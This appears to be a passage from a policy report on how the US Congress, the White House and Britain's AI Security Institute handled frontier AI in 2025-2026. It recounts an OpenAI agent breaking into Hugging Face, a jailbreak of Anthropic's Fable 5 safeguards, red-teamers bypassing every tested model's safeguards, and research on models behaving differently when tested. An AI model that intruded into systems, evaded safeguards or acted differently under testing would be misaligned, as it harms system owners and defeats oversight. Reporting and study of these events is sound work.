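Leaders decide which bills get a vote. NEPM reports that leaders of both parties had responded with indifference to the task force's work and the Great American AI Act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Johnson's inexperience with AI may partly explain his opposition to a moratorium, but the reason he gives is competition with China, a concern many Republicans share. The leaders have been readier to act on chip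 exports. After a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China, both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding export limits to the annual defence bill.

Committee chairs also protect their territory. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, which could spare a bill like Obernolte's from having to go through eight others. Some of the incoming chairs have lobbied against such a committee (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

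Companies have tried to write the rules as well as influence the members. In October 2026 a leaked draft showed that Anthropic had been circulating its own federal AI bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Campaign groups backed by the AI industry had already spent millions for and against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who made AI regulation central to his run for Congress and lost his primary in June. Members would notice that spending whichever side it supported. But lobbying can't easily explain why Congress hasn't passed even the mildest measures. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that the large developers and the safety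 campaigners both support disclosure and outside audits.

The dispute over state laws probably did more to hold up those measures. Companies and most Republican leaders wanted a federal law to replace the states' rules, and most Democrats would not give up state laws for a weaker federal one. Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they expected to win at least one chamber in November. In September most members left Washington until after the election, although Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess.

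The Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that there is now almost no chance of this Congress overriding state laws. A presidential veto could still block legislation. Overturning a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to overturn it, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December, Maloy was the only Republican on any of the three frontier proposals.

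Some members may cast those votes partly out of ambition. Obernolte's knowledge of AI appears to have helped him into the party leadership, and Trahan was planning her own leadership bid. Ambition can also lead members to introduce bills for show, since they get attention for a bill even if it never reaches a vote.

### The four facts

Johnson, 54, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, 65, had the most control over whether an AI bill got a vote in 2025 and 2026. Neither trained in a technical field; Johnson is a lawyer and Thune has a business degree. Among those who wrote the main frontier proposals, Obernolte, 56, has a master's in AI, and Beyer, 76, was studying for one in machine learning. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff, 66, a lawyer who has spent four years talking to AI researchers and companies, calls himself "far from an expert."

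For technical help, Congress could turn to the Government Accountability Office's science and technology team of more than 100 people, the Congressional Research Service, and members' own aides. It has had no dedicated technology office since it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. None of these staff test frontier models. Within the federal government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that. In November 2026 more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI incidents quickly by using members' contacts in companies, government and the intelligence agencies.

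Throughout this period, Congress had the legal authority to demand documents and testimony and to pass laws that fined developers or stopped a release. It passed no laws governing frontier developers.

By early December 2026, the United States still had no binding federal statute on frontier AI. The response lag so far was 48 months measured from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, or a little over four months measured from OpenAI's admission in July 2026 that its agent had broken into Hugging Face. The time to first enforcement has not started because there is no rule to enforce.

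## The White House and Anthropic's models, 2026

Congress passed no rule for frontier developers, but in June 2026 the executive branch forced two of the most capable models off the market within two days of hearing a warning about them. President Trump had promised to leave the industry alone, and he revoked Joe Biden's order on AI soon after his inauguration in January 2025. His first two AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were experts in technology investment, not in testing models, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

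### Mythos in the spring

By early 2026 the administration had fallen out with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract. The Defense Department wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no American business had received that label before. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

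In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks by itself. The company thought the model was too dangerous for general release. It gave access first to 12 American technology and financial firms and then, after consulting security agencies, to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

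On 17 April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Amodei. According to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), one worry was that hackers could use a tool like Mythos to break into the US financial system, and the Treasury also wanted to use Mythos itself. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). The reply may have been offhand, but it fits other accounts in which Bessent led the response.

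The better relations did not last. The administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut the firm off quickly when the government asked. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released its next models.

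### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but called it off, saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Twelve days later he signed a milder version. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

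The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to offer the government early access to those models and to consult it about which outside partners should get them first. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It does not mention the testing centre CAISI, and it includes the Commerce Department only as one of several offices to consult.

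The voluntary design was partly a legal necessity. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not have made approval compulsory without an existing or new statute, and that courts would have quickly blocked an attempt. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, still reads the order and the national security memorandum that followed on 6 June as a turn towards caution.

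### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to get round the safeguards, and told Anthropic.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call on another subject with White House officials, who sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

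Accounts of the next day differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports two versions. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unexplained national security threat. An administration official said the government had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. Politico reported, according to Digital Today, that it took about an hour and a quarter to reach Amodei and that three calls with about six senior officials followed. Sacks said Amodei refused to fix the problem and the administration then acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

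Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

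Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The powers it relied on were never meant for models that the public uses over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The controls ended before any court ruled on them.

### The technical advice

Lutnick signed the letter, but he was one of several people who influenced the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Politico's list of officials who took part in the discussions, which Transformer repeats, includes nobody from CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline.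 Transformer concludes that this work had little influence on the outcome. Fall met Anthropic for technical talks the following Monday, three days after the order.

The technical question was whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do the same. If so, withdrawing Fable did not protect anyone from this technique.

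Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the administration, whose officials told Politico they had "proof" of a security problem, never published its evidence or the order itself. The public learned of the government's own technical assessment from Anthropic, which said CAISI had later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Officials may also have asked for something impossible. According to press accounts, they wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts believe every current model can be jailbroken in some way. An adviser who knew how developers test models could have explained this and helped them ask for a more realistic fix. Still, an official with no technical training could reasonably have been alarmed, because Anthropic itself had described models of this class as superhuman hackers and one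 of its largest investors had just reported a hole in the safeguards.

Disputes among officials made good advice harder to use. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy and Krishnan were about to leave. Most of this comes from anonymous insiders, who may have wanted to make their own side look good.

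### The models return and GPT-5.6 waits

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended on 16 June without a deal. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable became available again the next day.

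By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its research.

Meanwhile, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of organisations that the government had vetted. It added that it did not think this should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration later approved a wider release. Transformer reports that CAISI was again only marginally involved.

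Several observers concluded that the voluntary scheme was no longer voluntary. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, says the delay showed that the Fable decision was not special treatment for one company. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar point in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

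The limits on GPT-5.6 make it harder to blame the Fable decision entirely on hostility to Anthropic. They don't rule hostility out, though, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch. In early August the White House met AI companies to discuss a finished framework for testing models. The same day, Senate Democrats called the administration's approach unpredictable (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

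### CAISI and its new name

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models for abilities that threaten national security, often before release. Developers frequently give them versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that they can measure what the model itself can do. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements. Some testing takes place in classified settings. No law requires developers to submit models or officials to act on the results.

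The centre is small but has strong researchers. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million. Britain's AISI has roughly six to eight times as much, depending on whether the loan is counted.

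The political leadership made CAISI's work harder in 2026. Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. Fall replaced him and resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director.

In May the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website that described the new testing agreements. In June, the month of the export controls, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models. In August members of Congress began asking why, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI.

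By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the public has no official account of the arrangement.

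### Congress tries to fund it

Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law, so that a future administration could not easily abolish it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, but it has not become law. It would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much was needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

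Transformer gives a more mundane reason for the lower figure. A House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The bill would only authorize that spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that it struggles to recruit because companies pay much more. The administration and Congress agreed in public that the centre was short of money, but more money would not make officials listen to it. Obernolte's original package would have moved CAISI out of NIST and had it license the organisations that audit AI companies, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department. The current bill only orders a study of such changes.

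### What Trump said, and when

Trump's public statements changed more often than his policy did. In late July, after OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, he told reporters that his administration was looking at controls while making sure the country stayed ahead (Sen, *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach*, 2026). About ten days later, he was resisting new controls from Congress (PYMNTS, *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls*, 2026).

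Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, and on 12 September Amodei called for companies to slow down. Share prices fell. On 14 September Trump posted six messages about AI, calling the idea that it would destroy the world a "hoax" and comparing it with the Russia investigation. Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* also notes that data centres had become an issue in the November elections. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But the same day he told a technology conference by phone that "we have to be a little bit careful", according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*.

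Fifteen days later Trump hosted technology leaders at the White House and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord. Each company that develops or deploys frontier models is supposed to monitor them for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". No one can enforce it, though it allows for its measures to become law later, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The administration has not explained how it will check compliance.

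On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead. It reports to him and Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the force's four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, and Michael and Kupor came from the business side of the technology industry. Trump also asked his council of science and technology advisers, which now includes Sacks, for a report on AI's risks.

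In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The two governments had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI.

Trump was fairly consistent about who should set limits. He opposed rules from Congress throughout, and accepted only limits that his own officials controlled, that companies adopted voluntarily, or that he discussed with another head of state.

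### Age, advisers, events and interests

Trump turned 80 two days after the export controls. His age could hardly explain why he dropped an order in May and signed a similar one in June, or why he went from considering controls in July to calling the danger a hoax in September. It might still affect how he deals with AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as famously avoiding email. But Vice President JD Vance, who is 42, also rejected calls for tighter controls. This is weak evidence against an effect of age, since vice presidents seldom contradict presidents. Bernie Sanders, who is five years older than Trump, wants to ban superintelligence.

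Events explain when the administration acted better than they explain what it did. It acted soon after Jassy's call, and Trump spoke soon after OpenAI's admission and Amodei's appeal. But the responses did not match the seriousness of the events. The administration issued no binding order after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, whereas researchers' discovery of a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of two models. One difference is that OpenAI's models were experimental, so there was no public release to stop. The administration's bad relations with Anthropic may be another.

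Advisers seem to have influenced the form the action took. Bessent's concern for the banks got Anthropic a meeting in April, and he was the official Jassy called in June. In September Trump closely echoed the language of Sacks, who had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". Basu thinks this story appealed to Trump because it fitted his existing grievances, so the advice may have worked mainly because he already agreed with it.

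Political and economic interests best explain Trump's steady opposition to binding rules. Basu lists the race with China, data centre construction, the rising stock market and the technology leaders competing for his attention. All of these gave Trump reasons to dislike a slowdown, and none depends on his age or his knowledge of machine learning. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody outside the White House can observe how he weighed them.

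### The case for the executive

The strongest point in the administration's favour is speed. It met Anthropic within weeks of the Mythos announcement, signed an order in June, and stopped a model the day after receiving a warning. Its controls were also reversible, in line with Collingridge's advice. They lasted 18 days, and by the end Anthropic had a better classifier and had made firmer promises to the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

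The speed also caused problems. Customers lost a product with almost no notice, and other developers had to guess what would get a model blocked. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of deciding about individual companies without clear rules. If companies cannot tell which findings will lead to a ban, they may become less willing to report what they find.

Secrecy about the details of a test can also be justified. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and a public list of what the government tests for would help developers prepare models to pass. These reasons don't justify hiding a test's existence or its general conclusion. They also don't explain why Anthropic, which already knew how its model worked, received a letter with no specifics.

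Bringing CAISI closer to the president might give its findings the influence they lacked in June, because its evaluators could warn the people who make the decisions. It might also get a larger budget. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could bury or soften findings that are bad for the industry. The move could have both effects. Publishing at least a summary of each evaluation would let outsiders see whether officials had ignored the advice, but the administration has stopped publishing any.

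### The four facts

On 12 June 2026 Trump was 79, Wiles was 69, Lutnick was 64 and Bessent was 63. None had technical training. Trump made his career in property and television, Lutnick and Bessent in finance, and Wiles in political campaigns.

White House officials could call on CAISI's small team of specialists, the NSA, and the National Cyber Director's office. The NSA's view seems to have mattered more than CAISI's. CAISI has had no permanent director since Fall resigned.

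The executive branch's legal authority over frontier models came from export law, which let it restrict access for foreigners and, in practice, for everyone. No court has decided whether the law reaches that far. The executive branch has no statutory power to license models before release or to enforce the September accord.

How quickly the White House responded depends on what counts as a rule. The first binding order came about two months after Mythos was announced in April and one day after Jassy's warning. Anthropic complied within five hours, but the order covered one company and lasted 18 days. By early December, about eight months after Mythos, the executive branch had no general binding rule in force. Counted from ChatGPT's launch or from OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, its lag so far is the same as Congress's.

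## Britain's AI Security Institute

CAISI's small team tested Anthropic's models in June 2026 and had little say in what happened to them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the same kind of work with several times the money, and ministers seem to listen to it more. But it has no legal power either, and in September 2026 American developers withheld new models from it at the White House's request.

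### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch, Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. Sunak traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street that year with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which republishes a New York Times article. His government had announced the taskforce a month earlier, so the meeting probably raised his ambitions for work already under way.

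In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks. More practically, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI promised to "deepen access" to their models for testing, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, to do the testing. It evaluated 16 models in its first year.

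The institute got its present name under the next government. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at a security conference in Munich. In a letter to the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

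Sunak's Conservatives lost power in July 2024, and the new Labour government kept funding the institute. The US Congress, by contrast, closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 after a similar change of party control.

### Who the government hired

The government exempted AISI from the usual civil service pay limits. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), still far less than AI companies pay. The Star reports that many recruits gave up multimillion-dollar packages and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty".

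The Star put the AI Security Institute's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. In June the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, plus others from Downing Street, the national security agencies and private companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had run OpenAI's governance team and also advised the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, studied at Harvard.

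People hired from the companies bring their loyalties into government along with their knowledge. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 it looked like it might soon be worth $900 billion, so he gave up a great deal of money. Junior staff who hope to return to the companies have the same conflict of interest as some of the fellows in Congress. But one person's leniency towards a company is easier to spot when 100 colleagues understand the subject.

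Staff turnover has also affected the institute's leadership. Leung gave up both her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's part-time vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November Beaumont was no longer in charge, and the directors were Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, and Nate Burnikell.

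### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, on 7 April 2026. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days later. The short gap suggests that it had the model before the announcement.

The first tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

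Each of those challenges tests one skill, while a real attack needs dozens of steps in the right order. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

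Mythos Preview also failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is poor evidence that it cannot attack industrial equipment.

The institute acknowledged that its simulated networks had no defenders watching them and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones. It advised organisations to install security updates, restrict access and keep proper logs. A minister with no technical training could act on this assessment, because it identifies who is in most danger and what they should do first.

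The findings soon became outdated. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend by a wide margin.

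### Safeguards, oversight and system cards

Davies's team tries to get models to give help that their developers have trained them to refuse. It broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, then told OpenAI how. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of such work. The time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safeguards rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Even so, they had bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. This finding had been public for six months when American officials reportedly wanted unbreakable safeguards from Anthropic.

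The institute also studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, including whether models can detect tests and behave differently during them. In November 2026 its directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Developers report some of AISI's findings in their system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. Transformer reports that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. The listed vulnerabilities are good evidence that AISI finds real problems, because a company has little reason to report weaknesses that don't exist. The lack of any from CAISI is weaker evidence about its work, because it does some of its testing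 in classified settings. AISI also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies.

### AISI and CAISI compared

Published comparisons of the two bodies' budgets differ widely because they count different things.

| Source | British figure | American figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, summer 2026 | One year's funding | About $15m for 2026, including half of a $10m loan | Almost 6 |
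| Associated Press, November 2026 | One year's budget | About $10m a year, without the loan | About 8 |
| The Star, May 2026 | £360m in total | About $10m for 2026 | 48, if divided |

The first two ratios are reasonable. AISI receives £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The Star used. Dividing that by $15 million gives 5.9, and dividing it by $10 million gives 8.8, slightly more than the ratio in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Star's £360 million would fund AISI for more than five years at the current rate, so it is not an annual figure and shouldn't be compared with one year of CAISI's funding.

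AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, by Transformer's count, which would give CAISI around 30 people. AISI has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing equipment and can award more than £15 million in research grants. The gap between the two institutes will probably widen, because the October 2026 Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, though the effect on its yearly income depends on how many years the money must cover.

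Funding is only part of the difference between AISI and CAISI. Transformer finds that AISI has more influence across its government, partly through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks. Its access to the prime minister may matter as much. AISI's chief technology officer also advised him for most of 2026, whereas the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

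### Access by permission

No British law requires developers to show AISI their models, and AISI cannot stop a release. The Star reports that AISI staff do not learn how companies train their top models, although the institute describes its access to companies' development methods as "privileged". Both could be true if companies explain their general approach but not the details.

This arrangement's weakness became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although similar American organisations had it. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) was reporting in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold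 new AI models* that neither company would submit its next models.

The White House, which had made the request, dropped it in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. By then the dispute had lasted about six weeks.

A law might not have prevented this. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company under pressure from Washington might prefer to leave the British market for a while. Under such a law, though, refusing would at least have cost the company sales, and testing would have been a legal duty rather than a favour ministers had to ask for.

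### Three prime ministers and no bill

At Bletchley, Sunak said that binding requirements would probably be necessary in the end, but that legislation takes time and "you need to know exactly what you're legislating for" (Heren, *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'*). The institute's tests would supply the evidence. This is a reasonable answer to the Collingridge dilemma, provided that somebody eventually acts on it.

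Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Under Keir Starmer, officials drafted a bill that would reportedly have made the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and moved AISI to arm's length from ministers (Tony Blair Institute, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*). The bill never reached Parliament, which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article by a supporter of a bill, blamed on competing priorities. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, the government stressed the institute's "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

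Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and soon faced demands for an AI law from two committees. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. British law mostly applies when someone puts an AI system to use, so responsibility falls on the user rather than the developer, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee was especially worried about discrimination and privacy, neither of which is on Kyle's list of the institute's concerns. The data protection regulator was less worried and told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* notes.

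Alex Sobel, the MP who chairs the committee, proposed emergency shutdown powers in March with input from the campaign group that briefs parliamentarians. The government has since rejected a "kill switch". Sobel has also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, but such bills seldom become law without government support. The government made no commitments by its deadline for answering the committee, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* by Privacy International, which is itself campaigning for a bill.

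In November the Commons business committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to access models or halt a dangerous release. It wants a bill in the next session of Parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee would give the missing powers to a new regulator and keep AISI as the source of technical evidence, while ministers decide how much risk is acceptable. The LabourList contributor would rather make AISI the regulator, which would be quicker because the experts already work there. But companies now show AISI their weaknesses partly because it can't punish them, and they might be less open with a body that could. The committee's plan seems better for that reason, although a new regulator would have to compete with AISI for the same scarce experts.

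### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "tipping point" where it could improve itself without human direction. He was drawing on a letter he had asked the institute to publish, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. De Zoete and Burnikell thought AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee them, but said they were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

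As a remedy, Burnham proposes an agreement among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for this "Manchester Compact". People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered AISI's help to other countries.

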